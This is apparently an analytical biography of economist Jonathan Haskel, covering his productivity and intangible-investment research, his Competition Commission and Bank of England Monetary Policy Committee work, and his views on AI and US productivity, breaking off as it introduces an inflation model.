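# Jonathan Haskel's career: productivity research, the Bank of England and the Office for Budget Responsibility

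## Education, university posts and early research on firms

Jonathan Haskel is a British economist who studies why some firms, industries and countries produce more than others from similar resources. Since 1 September 2026 he has chaired the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that produces the UK's official economic and fiscal forecasts. From 2018 to 2024 he was an outside member of the Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets UK interest rates. He also spent seven years on the board of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the source of the country's main economic statistics. For most of his career, he has worked mainly as a university economist.

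Most of his research concerns productivity, which economists measure in two ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker where hours are not available. It rises when workers get more machinery, even if nobody has found a better way of doing the work. Total factor productivity (TFP) removes that effect by subtracting the contributions of measured labour and capital from output growth. Because TFP is the remainder, it also includes the effects of whatever statisticians fail to count. That can include intangible investment, meaning spending on lasting assets that are not physical, such as software, research, design, training and organisation. Haskel tries to measure this investment in his later books and papers.

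Most of the dates below come from Haskel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018). Those for the MPC and the statistics board come from the biography on the Bank of England's *Jonathan Haskel* page.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1981–1984 | BSc in economics, University of Bristol |
| 1984–1990 | MSc (1985) and PhD (1990) in economics, London School of Economics |
| 1987–1988 | Temporary lecturer, University of Bristol |
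| 1988–1990 | Research officer, Centre for Business Strategy, London Business School |
| 1990–2008 | Economics department, Queen Mary, University of London; head of department from 2003 |
| 2001–2009 (2010 in some sources) | Member of the Competition Commission's reporting panel |
| 2008 onwards | Professor of economics, Imperial College Business School; now on long-term leave |
| 2015–2018 | Member of the committees that decide competition cases for two financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator |
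| February 2016 – January 2023 | Non-executive director, UK Statistics Authority |
| September 2018 – August 2024 | External member of the MPC, two terms |
| September 2026 onwards | Chair of the OBR |

### Universities and honours

Haskel taught and published before he finished his doctorate. His first journal article, written with R. Jackman in 1988, was about the Community Programme, a government scheme for the long-term unemployed. At London Business School he wrote with the economist John Kay about British industrial productivity under Margaret Thatcher. He returned to the subject a decade later with much better data.

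He joined Queen Mary in 1990 and held a chair there by 2000. In the 1990s he published mostly on labour markets and industry, including how privatisation affected wages and jobs, whether skill shortages hold back productivity, and whether trade or technology explains rising wage inequality. A 2003 article in the *American Economic Review* used data on British twins to estimate how much education adds to earnings. At Imperial he was also the business school's research director (2008–2011), its academic director (2014–2016) and then director of its PhD programme.

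Haskel held three visiting posts abroad. He was a visiting researcher at the Australian National University from January to March 1995, and in the first half of 1997 he taught microeconomics to MBA students at New York University's Stern School of Business. From January to July 2012 he was at Dartmouth College's Tuck School of Business, where he taught a course on the economics of Europe. Matthew Slaughter, his co-author on trade, wages and foreign investment, was also based at Tuck.

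Haskel was an elected member of the Council of the Royal Economic Society from 2013 to 2016. He was also elected to the Conference on Research in Income and Wealth, a group that works on economic measurement. He then became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) in the June 2018 Birthday Honours, shortly before he joined the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC).

### The Competition Commission

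Haskel's first long public appointment was at the Competition Commission, which investigated mergers and markets until the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over its work. A small group of members, including lawyers, accountants, business people and academics, ran each inquiry. Haskel worked on inquiries into mobile phones, home credit and airports, and on the EMAP/ABI merger.

Sources disagree about when Haskel left the Competition Commission. He and the Bank of England both give his dates as 2001 to 2010, while HM Treasury's *Chancellor Announces Jonathan Haskel as Preferred Chair* (2026) gives 2001 to 2009. The Commission's own reports support the earlier date. Its 2008/09 annual report lists him as a member appointed in 2001, but he is missing from the list in the next year's report. The later report also says that members appointed around the same time as him normally served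 four years with an option of four more, so a full eight years would have ended in 2009.

The home credit inquiry ended in November 2006. Home credit firms make small cash loans and send agents to borrowers' homes to collect repayments. The Competition Commission's *Explanatory note to accompany the Home Credit Market Investigation Order* describes how lenders had to share data on their customers' payment records, so that borrowers who had repaid reliably could show this to rival lenders.

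The airports inquiry, which Haskel worked on in a group led by Christopher Clarke, had larger consequences. The Office of Fair Trading referred the airports market to the Commission in March 2007. BAA owned seven British airports: Heathrow, Gatwick, Stansted, Southampton, Edinburgh, Glasgow and Aberdeen. According to the CMA's *Evaluation of BAA market investigation remedies*, BAA's airports had 81% of London's runway capacity and served 62% of UK passengers.

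The group published its decision two years later, in the Competition Commission's *BAA ordered to sell three airports* (2009). BAA kept Heathrow but had to sell Gatwick and Stansted, to different buyers, and then its choice of Edinburgh or Glasgow, all within two years. The group argued that airports with one owner have no reason to compete. It accepted that price competition might be limited at first because London's airports were full and subject to price caps, but held that the capacity shortage and the price controls were themselves partly a result of common ownership. It judged that milder remedies, such as selling only one London airport or tightening regulation, would be insufficient.

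BAA challenged the decision before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, arguing that the remedy was disproportionate and that the participation of another member of the group, Peter Moizer, created an appearance of bias. The sales went ahead, though more slowly than the group had planned. According to the CMA, Gatwick was sold in 2009, Edinburgh in 2012 and Stansted in 2013. Haskel later published a related academic article, written with A. Iozzi and T. Valletti in 2013, on market structure and bargaining power at airports.

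### How much growth comes from replacing plants

The airports group expected competition to improve how existing businesses behave. Competition can also work by closing weak businesses and making room for better ones. In research published in 2003, Haskel tried to measure how much of Britain's productivity growth came from this second process.

In *Restructuring and Productivity Growth in UK Manufacturing*, Disney, Haskel and Heden (2003) studied the years 1980 to 1992 using individual returns from the Census of Production, the official survey of manufacturers. These returns had only recently become available to researchers. The working-paper version, Disney, Haskel and Heden (2000), describes the data in detail. The register covered around 140,000 plants a year. Every plant above a certain size, usually 100 employees, had to complete the full form, and the census sampled the smaller ones.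 Each plant had its own reference number, so the economists could count a new number as an opening and a missing one as a closure.

For each plant they calculated output per hour and total factor productivity (TFP). Their TFP measure subtracts materials as well as labour and capital, because a plant's gross output includes the value of what it buys in. A plant at the ninetieth percentile produced about two and a half times as much from the same inputs as one at the tenth, so moving production from less productive plants to more productive ones could in principle raise overall productivity a great deal.

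To find out how much it did matter, they split the growth of average productivity into parts. Let $p_{it}$ be the log productivity of plant $i$ in year $t$, $\theta_{it}$ its share of employment, and $P_t$ the weighted average over all plants. Over $k$ years, with $S$ for surviving plants, $N$ for new ones and $X$ for those that closed:

$$\Delta P_t=\sum_{S}\theta_{i,t-k}\Delta p_{it}+\sum_{S}\Delta\theta_{it}(p_{i,t-k}-P_{t-k})+\sum_{S}\Delta\theta_{it}\Delta p_{it}+\sum_{N}\theta_{it}(p_{it}-P_{t-k})-\sum_{X}\theta_{i,t-k}(p_{i,t-k}-P_{t-k})$$

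Suppose an industry has two plants of equal size, with productivity of 100 and 80. The weaker one closes and a new plant with productivity of 110 replaces it. Average productivity rises from 90 to 105, and the last two terms account for the whole increase, since the surviving plant has not improved. The split for British manufacturing was as follows.

| Source of growth, 1980–1992 | Labour productivity | TFP |
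|---|---|---|
| Improvement inside surviving plants | 48% | 5% |
| Survivors that started out more productive gaining share | 4% | 15% |
| Survivors gaining share as their productivity rose | −1% | 26% |
| Plants opening and closing | 49% | 54% |
| Average growth per year | 4.53% | 1.16% |

A second method, less sensitive to measurement error, raised the estimated contribution of surviving plants to TFP growth from 5% to 18%. The published article's main finding was therefore that shifts in production between plants accounted for half of labour productivity growth and 80–90% of TFP growth. The two shares differ because surviving plants shed many workers in the 1980s, which raised output per hour by leaving more capital for each worker but did little for TFP.

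About two thirds of the contribution of plant openings and closures to labour productivity growth came from firms with several plants, which shut poor ones and opened good ones. Most of the contribution therefore came from managers' decisions inside existing companies, perhaps under competitive pressure, rather than from new firms driving out old ones.

The TFP figure also depends heavily on the period. Improvement within surviving plants accounts for 5% of TFP growth over the whole period but 38% in the upswing of 1982 to 1989, using the same method. Comparing only 1980 with 1992 also means that if a plant opened in 1981 and improved for eleven years, its whole contribution is attributed to its opening. Disney and colleagues checked for this and found that most cohorts of new plants owed their 1992 productivity mainly to how productive they were when they opened. But when they added up year-by-year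 changes instead, the survivors' part rose to 48% of TFP growth. They thought that sum was hard to interpret because the survivors' market shares shift every year. Since the survivors' part can range from 5% to 48% depending on the accounting, the result is best taken as evidence that replacement mattered a lot, and not as a precise share. Criscuolo (2004), in *Import Competition, Productivity, and Restructuring in UK Manufacturing*, put the contribution of entry and exit to productivity growth at about 25% in the 1980s and 50% in the 1990s.

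### Whether foreign-owned plants help their neighbours

The same census records also showed who owned each plant, which allowed Haskel to study whether domestic firms learn from foreign-owned ones. Governments pay multinational companies to build factories partly in the hope that this will happen. Haskel, Pereira and Slaughter (2007), in *Does Inward Foreign Direct Investment Boost the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, looked for evidence of it in UK manufacturing from 1973 to 1992.

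An early draft, Haskel, Pereira and Slaughter (2001), sets out the method. The data covered around 10,000 plants a year, and a plant counted as foreign if an overseas investor held at least 20% of it. The foreign share of manufacturing employment rose from 14% to 23% over the period. The economists related changes in each domestic plant's output to changes in its inputs, in the competition it faced, and in the foreign share of employment in its industry and its region. They also allowed for general trends by year, industry and region. They therefore identified the effect by testing whether domestic plants did unusually well when foreign presence in their industry grew unusually fast.

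A rise of ten percentage points in the foreign share of an industry was associated with total factor productivity (TFP) about 0.5% higher in its domestic plants. The foreign share grew by roughly that much over the whole period, while manufacturing TFP rose by about 10%, so on this estimate foreign firms explain about a twentieth of the improvement. The effect looked stronger in smaller and less advanced plants, though few of the differences between groups were statistically significant. Foreign presence in the same region had no reliable effect, which fits poorly with one popular account of how domestic plants learn, in which workers leave a foreign factory and take its methods to a local employer.

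The main weakness is that this is a correlation. Foreign companies may pick industries where domestic plants are about to do well. Using earlier values of foreign presence reduces this problem but does not remove it, and the economists knew of no good variable in their data that would affect domestic productivity only through foreign investment. Results also vary between countries. Volosovych (2017), in *Foreign Investment and Domestic Productivity*, cites positive findings for Britain and the United States and a negative one for Venezuela.

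Haskel and colleagues nonetheless estimated that, if the effect were causal, each additional foreign job raised the output of domestic plants by about £2,400 a year in 2000 prices. They compared this with actual subsidies. Siemens opened a semiconductor plant on Tyneside with government support and closed it 18 months later. The subsidy cost £35,417 per job, against estimated spillovers of £3,430. Motorola's plant in Scotland lasted ten years, with a subsidy of £14,356 per job and estimated spillovers of £18,841. However, the gain went to other firms, and the government could expect to recover only about a third of it in tax.

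In both studies, the economists built up each plant's capital stock from its investment in buildings, machinery and vehicles. In June 2006 the Treasury gave Haskel a grant of £42,868 for a year's work on the UK's intangible assets.

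## Measuring investment in knowledge, with Corrado, Westlake and others

Haskel's plant studies could count a new machine as capital but not a new design, because statisticians recorded most spending on knowledge as a running cost. Suppose a manufacturer pays £1 million for a machine and £1 million to a consultancy to design a product that the manufacturer will sell for ten years. The machine counts as investment and so adds to GDP, but the design fee is treated as something the firm used up that year, like electricity, even though the design may outlast the machine. Measured output and the measured capital stock are then both too low.

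In *Measuring Capital and Technology* (2004), the American economists Corrado, Hulten and Sichel treat any business spending meant to raise future rather than current consumption as investment. Their list of intangible investments covers computerised information (software and databases), innovative property (R&D and design) and economic competencies (brands, training and the way a firm organises itself). By 2009, when they published *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth*, US statisticians had begun to count software as investment, but software was less than 15% of intangible spending. They put total intangible investment by US firms at about $1 trillion in 1999, roughly what those firms invested in physical assets.

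Some accountants object that firms make many of these assets for their own use, so no market price exists to check the figures against. Corrado and colleagues reply that firms also do some of their own construction, and that they buy plenty of knowledge from outside, including patents and consultancy. A harder problem is that knowledge has no natural unit. Economists must split spending on it into a price and a quantity, and any error in the price distorts the measured growth rate.

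### What changes in the growth equation

Growth accounting weights the growth of each input by its share of income. With knowledge left out, TFP growth is

$$g_{A'}=g_{Q'}-s'_L g_L-s'_K g_K$$

where $g$ is a growth rate, $Q'$ conventional output, $L$ hours, $K$ physical capital and $s'$ an income share. Corrado and colleagues add knowledge on both sides. New knowledge $N$ becomes part of output, with share $s_N$, and the accumulated stock $R$ becomes an input, with income share $s_R$:

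$$g_A=(1-s_N)g_{Q'}+s_N g_N-s_L g_L-s_K g_K-s_R g_R$$

In a hypothetical economy, output is 100 and grows 2% a year. Hours worked grow 0.5% and labour receives 70% of income, while physical capital grows 2% and its owners receive 30%. These inputs account for 0.95 percentage points of growth, which leaves TFP growth of 1.05%. If 10 of knowledge spending is then counted as investment, output becomes 110, and the extra 10 of income goes to the owners of the knowledge stock, which grows 3% a year. Income shares are now calculated out of 110, so labour's share falls from 70% to 64%.

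| Percentage points a year | Knowledge ignored | Knowledge investment grows 5% | Knowledge investment grows 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2.00 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Less hours | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Less physical capital | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Less knowledge stock | – | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| TFP growth (from unrounded figures) | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.77 |

Knowledge enters the sum twice, as output when firms produce it and as an input while they use it. The new TFP figure is therefore a weighted average of the old one and the gap between the growth of investment and the growth of the stock:

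$$g_A=\tfrac{100}{110}(1.05)+\tfrac{10}{110}(g_N-g_R)$$

If the stock grows 3% and investment grows 5%, the gap is plus 2 points and TFP growth rises. If investment grows only 1%, the gap is minus 2 points and TFP growth falls. Investment has to outgrow the stock by more than 1.05 points for TFP growth to rise, so if both grow at 3%, TFP growth slips to 0.95%.

When firms expand the work of building up knowledge, the old accounts count the extra hours but not the knowledge produced. When firms cut back, the knowledge they built up earlier still supports output, but the old accounts leave out that stock and count its contribution as TFP.

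### British and European data

Haskel applied the method to Britain in a 2009 article with Marrano and Wallis, and then to other countries with Corrado and the Italian economist Cecilia Jona-Lasinio. *Intangible Capital and Growth in Advanced Economies*, by Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, provides comparable figures on intangible investment for the United States, Norway and the 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2009, with full growth accounts for 14 countries. *Knowledge Spillovers, ICT and Productivity Growth* (Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio, 2013) sums up this work and attributes between a fifth and a third of labour productivity growth in the US and EU market sectors to intangible capital.

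These figures depend on estimates of what firms spend on knowledge they produce for their own use, usually based on the pay of the relevant occupations. As a check, a British survey asked around 400 firms how much time their staff spent developing software and long-lived data, and about other intangibles. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025), which Haskel co-wrote, reports that the answers imply total intangible investment of about 15% of market-sector value added, the same as the established method gives. Data alone came to about 10%, and software to 4%. Official accounts largely leave out data as a separate asset, so the survey suggests that they still miss a good deal of investment, though some of that data work overlaps with assets such as marketing and design.

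### The argument of the two books

In *Capitalism without Capital* (2017), Haskel and the policy researcher Stian Westlake examine what happens to an economy as this kind of investment grows. Their argument starts from four properties, which Haskel calls the four S's in an interview with Social Science Space.

Knowledge assets are scalable. A software company can serve a million more customers with little extra capital, while an airline would need more aircraft. Intangible spending is also usually a sunk cost, because few buyers want half-finished software or another company's training programme, whereas a failed delivery firm can sell its vans. Spillovers arise because rivals can copy a good design or business method without paying for it. Knowledge assets also have synergies, meaning they are often worth more together. Haskel's example in Imperial College's profile is Google Docs, which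 is worth far more alongside Gmail and Drive.

Haskel and Westlake trace several familiar complaints about rich economies to these properties. Scalability and synergies favour companies that are already large, so the gap between leading firms and the rest widens. Sunk costs make banks wary of lending, because they cannot repossess an idea. Synergies between people benefit big cities, where a scriptwriter might meet an effects specialist, more than villages.

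In *Restarting the Future* (2022), Haskel and Westlake argue that institutions and rules designed for an economy of factories now hold back investment in knowledge. Banks lend against collateral that knowledge-based firms lack, tax systems favour debt over equity, and planning restrictions stop successful cities from growing. They say research funding and patent law have to reward new ideas without blocking firms that want to combine existing ones. They also argue that spending more on knowledge will achieve less than hoped unless finance, cities and public bodies change too.

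In theory, the four properties of intangibles could raise or lower growth, because scalability encourages firms to invest more while spillovers encourage them to invest less. Economists need data to tell whether intangibles help to explain the slow productivity growth since 2008.

### Whether intangibles explain the slowdown

Haskel told Imperial College that intangible investment in Britain grew more slowly after the financial crisis, which reduced spillovers and limited how far companies could scale up, and that "it's this that has caused our productivity to stagnate".

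In *Accounting for the slowdown in UK* (2022), Haskel and Peter Goodridge reached a more modest conclusion. They counted the full range of intangibles as investment and built growth accounts for each industry and type of asset before and after the crisis. By 2019, UK labour productivity was 27 log points, or about 24%, below the level it would have reached at its 2000–07 growth rate. Movement of workers between industries did not contribute to this gap, and changes in the mix of workers if anything narrowed it. Counting all intangibles explained about 5% of the slowdown. Slower growth in capital accounted for 35%, with 25 points from physical capital and only 10 from intangible capital. Slower TFP growth therefore accounted for well over half the slowdown.

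Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a rival account in *The Productivity J-Curve*. When a major technology arrives, firms spend heavily on reorganising around it. Statisticians miss this investment, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when the benefits arrive. The two cases in the worked example therefore happen one after the other. On this account, a slowdown can be partly a measurement error, because statistics that leave out intangible investment miss some of the growth that took place.

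Haskel and Westlake had considered the measurement explanation in VoxEU's *Productivity and secular stagnation in the intangible economy*. They answered that adding the missing intangibles raises the level of investment relative to GDP but barely changes its trend. The 5% in the British study fits this. The J-curve also requires uncounted investment to have grown faster than the stock after 2008, while the investment Haskel can measure slowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could still be right about spending that no survey captures, but their argument would then be very hard to test.

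Haskel and Westlake's preferred explanation is spillovers. If firms learn from one another's knowledge, slower growth in intangible capital will reduce productivity well beyond the firms that cut back, and measured TFP will weaken. Their comparison of TFP growth and intangible capital growth in twelve countries before and after the recession is suggestive, but a deep recession could easily have depressed both. Spillovers may also have weakened. The economist James Bessen argues that dominant companies now guard their software closely. If he is right, each pound of knowledge spending benefits other firms less than it used to, and more spending would not fix the problem. Bontadini and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and add that rivals struggle to copy assets that depend on proprietary data.

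By July 2026 Haskel's emphasis had shifted. An MP asked him how far low R&D explained British stagnation. According to the transcript in the Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel CBE* (2026), Haskel pointed to £7.7 billion of R&D tax credits and said the problem was probably not too little R&D. He said industry had failed to turn R&D into productivity, and economic shocks and a weak public sector had made things worse. This does not contradict the books, because R&D is only one kind of intangible, but it differs from the claim that slower investment in knowledge caused the stagnation.

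### AI and the US productivity record

At the same hearing, Haskel told the Treasury Committee that recent US productivity performance was astonishing and "mostly explained by the beginnings of AI". This claim is based on the 2025 paper by Bontadini and colleagues, who regard AI as both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and an "innovation in the method of innovation". They compare it to hybrid corn, which gave breeders a way to create new varieties for each region. AI helps firms write software, design products and do research, so it should raise productivity in producing knowledge as well as in using it.

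National accounts have no separate entry for AI, so the economists measured software instead, including R&D on software. They calculated its contribution to labour productivity growth as

$$v_S\,g_{A,S}+s_S\,(g_{K,S}-g_L)$$

The first term, the production effect, is TFP growth in the software-producing industries multiplied by their share of the economy. The second, the use effect, is growth in software capital per hour across all businesses multiplied by the share of income that software capital earns. The data are official US figures for businesses outside farming.

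| | 2012–2017 | 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth per year | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Contribution of software | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| TFP growth per year, all businesses | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| TFP growth per year, software industries | 2.5% | 5.6% |

In the later period, the production effect was 0.37 points a year and the use effect was 0.67. So software accounted for about half of productivity growth and half of its acceleration, although the software industries make up only about 6% of the business economy.

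Half is less than "mostly", and that half covers all software, including payroll systems and cloud storage. More than five of the seven years had also passed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Bontadini and colleagues can explain the timing, since machine learning was already in commercial use and Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. But they also say that further research is needed to show whether advances in AI caused the acceleration.

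Part of the acceleration may come from the statistics. US statisticians introduced a quality-adjusted price index for cloud computing in data from 2016 onwards. This left GDP unchanged but altered how the accounts divide it between industries, so it may have raised measured TFP growth in software just as the second period began. The first period was also unusually weak. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) puts US productivity growth over the 2010s at about 1.5% a year on an economy-wide measure, well above the 0.8% starting point used here. Syverson also thinks the pandemic swing in productivity was probably mostly a measurement effect, but this matters less because productivity rose and then fell back before the period ended.

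A calculation based on workers' use of AI suggests a smaller role for the technology. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* multiplies the increase in working hours spent using generative AI by the efficiency gains that studies report. This gives a boost of 0.25 to 0.5 points over the past year, which the magazine calls "almost certainly too generous" because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. If generative AI added no more than that by early 2026, it is unlikely to have added a full point a year from 2017. Ordinary software and cloud computing therefore seem a better explanation for most of what Haskel and colleagues measured.

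Researchers also disagree about how the gains arise. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that the gains from AI did not come mainly from firms acquiring more capital, whereas the use effect is the larger part of Haskel's estimate. Some of the difference may arise because most firms rent AI through the cloud and record the rent as a running cost, as they once did with software and design.

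Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add about 1 point a year to US labour productivity growth in the long run. They assume that knowledge production makes up 15% of the economy, that its TFP grows 2.5 points faster than elsewhere, and that labour earns 60% of income. The direct gain is 0.15 × 2.5, or 0.38 points, and the extra capital that firms then build up adds (0.15 ÷ 0.60) × 2.5, or 0.63. For Europe, with a share of 10% and an advantage of 1 point, the total is about 0.3. The 2.5 comes from the increase in software's TFP lead over other businesses, from 2.1 points to 4.7. They therefore make the generous assumption that the whole increase is due to generative AI and extends to marketing, design and every other intangible.

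### The falling price of rented AI

Haskel also told MPs that quality-adjusted prices for rented computing were falling by 30% to 40% a year. This figure appears to come from *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft by the same four economists (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026). They collected 21 AI model releases from March 2023 to March 2026 and averaged each model's listed prices for input and output tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. They divided this average by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. After dropping two outliers and giving less weight to six expensive launches, they found that listed prices fell 24.5% a year and quality-adjusted prices 38.5%.

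The calculation uses only 19 releases, so the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 14% to 56%. Haskel (2026), in *Our AI work*, puts the fall at 30%. The quality adjustment is also debatable, because it divides by a score whose scale has no natural zero. It treats a model that scores 150 as about 15% better than one that scores 130, but that ratio means little.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) finds a much faster fall in prices with a different method, which uses changes in the price of a fixed level of performance, together with estimates of algorithmic progress. It estimates that quality-adjusted US AI output grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on AI computing grew by over 140%, which implies that prices fell by nearly 90% a year. The two methods give such different results because last year's abilities quickly become cheap, while the newest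 models, which Haskel and colleagues track, stay expensive.

Even a very rapid fall in the price of computing need not transform the rest of the economy quickly. Bontadini and colleagues estimated how firms in nine industries and twelve countries responded to changes in the prices of capital and labour between 1998 and 2019. Firms switched towards whatever became cheaper, but too little to raise its share of their costs. When the economists simulated a 10% annual fall in the price of computing and software, the share of costs going to these inputs shrank to zero within 30 years, and labour's share rose. In the growth equation, that would steadily reduce the weight on the fastest-improving input. The estimates use data from before generative AI, and the economists accept that AI could change how firms combine tasks and so reverse the result.

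## Six years of interest-rate votes at the Bank of England, 2018 to 2024

When Haskel joined the MPC in September 2018, its main tool was Bank Rate, the interest rate that the Bank of England pays commercial banks on money they hold with it. A rise in Bank Rate makes mortgages and business loans more expensive, so households and firms spend less and companies find it harder to raise prices. The full effect takes more than a year. The government sets a target of 2% annual consumer price inflation, and the committee decides what interest rate will achieve it. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below 2%, the Governor has to write to the Chancellor.

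Five of the nine members work at the Bank: the Governor, three deputy governors and the chief economist. The Chancellor appoints the other four from outside, for up to two three-year terms. Singleton explains in *Imperial economist re-appointed to Bank of England’s Monetary Policy Committee* that these external members are independent and do not represent particular groups. At the end of each meeting the Governor proposes a rate and all nine vote. Anyone who votes against it states the rate they preferred, and the Bank publishes the names.

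Philip Hammond, then Chancellor, chose Haskel to replace Ian McCafferty and cited his "expertise in productivity and innovation", according to Singleton in *Imperial professor joins Bank of England Monetary Policy Committee*. Critics objected that the Treasury had picked the only man on a shortlist of five when Silvana Tenreyro was the only woman on the committee. Rishi Sunak, by then Chancellor, reappointed Haskel in June 2021.

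Haskel voted against the majority at 14 meetings.

| Decision announced | Committee's decision | Split | What Haskel wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Nov 2019, 19 Dec 2019, 30 Jan 2020 | Hold at 0.75% | 7–2 each time | 0.5% |
| 7 May 2020 | Keep bond-buying target at £645bn | 7–2 | £745bn |
| 3 Feb 2022 | Raise to 0.5% | 5–4 | 0.75% |
| 5 May 2022 | Raise to 1% | 6–3 | 1.25% |
| 16 June 2022 | Raise to 1.25% | 6–3 | 1.5% |
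| 22 Sept 2022 | Raise to 2.25% | 5–3–1 | 2.5% |
| 3 Aug 2023 | Raise to 5.25% | 6–2–1 | 5.5% |
| 21 Sept 2023 | Hold at 5.25% | 5–4 | 5.5% |
| 2 Nov 2023, 14 Dec 2023 | Hold at 5.25% | 6–3 each time | 5.5% |
| 1 Feb 2024 | Hold at 5.25% | 6–2–1 | 5.5% |
| 1 Aug 2024 | Cut to 5% | 5–4 | 5.25% |

At the July 2026 hearing, Haskel described two ways of disagreeing with colleagues (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). One was to give more weight to other indicators, especially those that change early. The other was to set out the economic model behind the disagreement, for example by saying he thought inflation responded more strongly to unemployment than they believed. He based his first dissents on indicators and increasingly explained later ones by setting out his model.

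### Votes for a cut before the pandemic

In November 2019 inflation was 1.7%, and the Bank expected it to fall to about 1.25% by the spring. Most members wanted to hold Bank Rate because unemployment was below 4%, pay was growing at close to 4% a year and the risk of a no-deal Brexit had just receded. Haskel and another external member, Michael Saunders, voted for a cut. Zawya's *Bank of England surprises as two MPC members vote for rate cut* reports that economists polled by Reuters had expected a unanimous decision.

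The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2019) gives the reasons. Haskel and Saunders thought the headline unemployment rate probably lagged behind changes in the economy. Vacancies were falling sharply and more people had recently become unemployed, which both suggested that the labour market had already begun to weaken.

In January they added a second argument, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting ending on 29 January 2020* (2020). They said the committee should respond early to risks because Bank Rate was so low that there was little room to cut it later. By then inflation had dropped to 1.3%. Business surveys had improved after the December election, but mostly in firms' expectations, which had been a poor guide to growth in recent years.

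The pandemic arrived within weeks, so nobody could test this argument. In March 2020 the committee unanimously cut Bank Rate in two steps to 0.1% and agreed to buy another £200 billion of bonds to lower longer-term borrowing costs. In May, Haskel and Saunders wanted to buy a further £100 billion, which the committee agreed to in June.

### The case against early tightening in 2021

By the summer of 2021 inflation had passed 2% and some members wanted to withdraw support. The Bank's chief economist, Andy Haldane, voted at two meetings to reduce the bond-buying limit from £895 billion to £845 billion, as *Telling it like it is* (2021) recounts. Saunders also moved towards tighter policy, but Haskel did not.

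Haskel (2021), in *Will the pandemic “scar” the economy?*, began with the economy's capacity. Business investment had fallen 12% in 2020, but the fall was in buildings and equipment, while spending on software and research had held up. Drawing on his research on intangibles, Haskel estimated that the lasting effect on output would be somewhere between a loss of 1.5% and a gain of 1.5%. The Bank expected a loss of about 1.25%, and the OBR 3%. (By 2026 Haskel thought the pandemic had damaged the labour market more than the Bank believed.)

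Greater capacity might seem to justify lower interest rates. Haskel pointed out that it can have the opposite effect at first, because people who expect to be better off may start spending before the extra capacity exists. He still opposed a rise, for four reasons:

- Prices had been unusually low in 2020, so annual comparisons exaggerated the current pressure. Energy accounted for almost half of the expected rise in inflation to just over 3% by the end of the year.
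- The committee had ignored temporary bursts before, when inflation reached 5% in 2011 and 3% in 2017.
- The Delta variant of the virus was spreading quickly.
- The furlough scheme, under which the government paid most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, would end in September.

Haskel concluded that "tight policy isn't the right policy" for the foreseeable future. His argument depended on people continuing to expect inflation to return to target, and on the committee acting if inflationary pressures became more permanent.

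### What changed, and the votes for larger rises

Inflation reached 5.4% in December 2021. Energy prices and shortages explained most of it, but the labour market had also tightened. About a million jobs were still on furlough just before the scheme closed, and many economists feared a jump in unemployment that did not happen. By September there were 0.8 vacancies for every unemployed person, compared with about 0.6 before the pandemic and a long-run average below 0.4.

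Haskel (2023), in *UK inflation since the pandemic*, recalled saying in Glasgow in November 2021 that rates would have to rise if this ratio showed the labour market tightening. But he voted to hold rates that month, while Saunders and Dave Ramsden voted for an immediate rise. Official figures ran about two months behind, so the committee did not know until mid-December that furlough had ended without mass unemployment. It then raised Bank Rate to 0.25%, with Haskel in the majority.

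From February 2022 Haskel wanted to raise interest rates faster. That month he, Saunders, Ramsden and Catherine Mann voted for a half-point rise to stop rapid pay growth and higher inflation expectations from becoming established. Haskel, Mann and Saunders made a similar case in May and June. In September, Haskel, Mann and Ramsden argued that raising rates faster would reduce the risk of a longer and more costly series of rises later.

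The change from July 2021 to February 2022 was large, but it was consistent with the condition Haskel had set. In July he saw an energy shock, with a million or more people still on furlough, but by February he saw a succession of price shocks and a shortage of workers.

### The estimate of investment lost after Brexit

Haskel thought Brexit had reduced how much the economy could produce, which partly determines how soon extra spending causes inflation. In an interview in February 2023, he estimated that weak investment since the 2016 referendum had cost about 1.3% of GDP, or £29 billion, roughly £1,000 per household. Business investment had been growing before the referendum and then stalled. Haskel compared actual investment with what firms would have invested if the earlier growth had continued, then calculated how much output the missing capital would have produced.

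Evidence from the time supports part of this. In the Bank of England's autumn 2019 business survey, more than half of firms named Brexit among their three main sources of uncertainty, and a separate measure of investment intentions was at its lowest since 2010.

The estimate depends on an assumption about how investment would have grown without Brexit. Investment before 2016 was still recovering from a deep recession, and its growth would probably have slowed anyway. The same 2019 minutes also describe a marked slowdown in investment across the G7 from the end of 2017, much of it apparently due to the trade war between the United States and China. An estimate that attributes the whole shortfall to Brexit includes some of the effect of that slowdown. The 1.3% is therefore more plausible as an upper estimate of the damage done through investment than as a central one, though it leaves out other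 possible costs of Brexit, such as lost trade.

### How the inflation model works

By late 2023 Haskel was explaining his votes with a formal model. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had built it for the United States. *What explains recent UK inflation?* (Haskel, Martin and Brandt, 2025) applied the model to British data from 1990 to early 2024. An earlier version of the analysis accompanied his 2023 speech.

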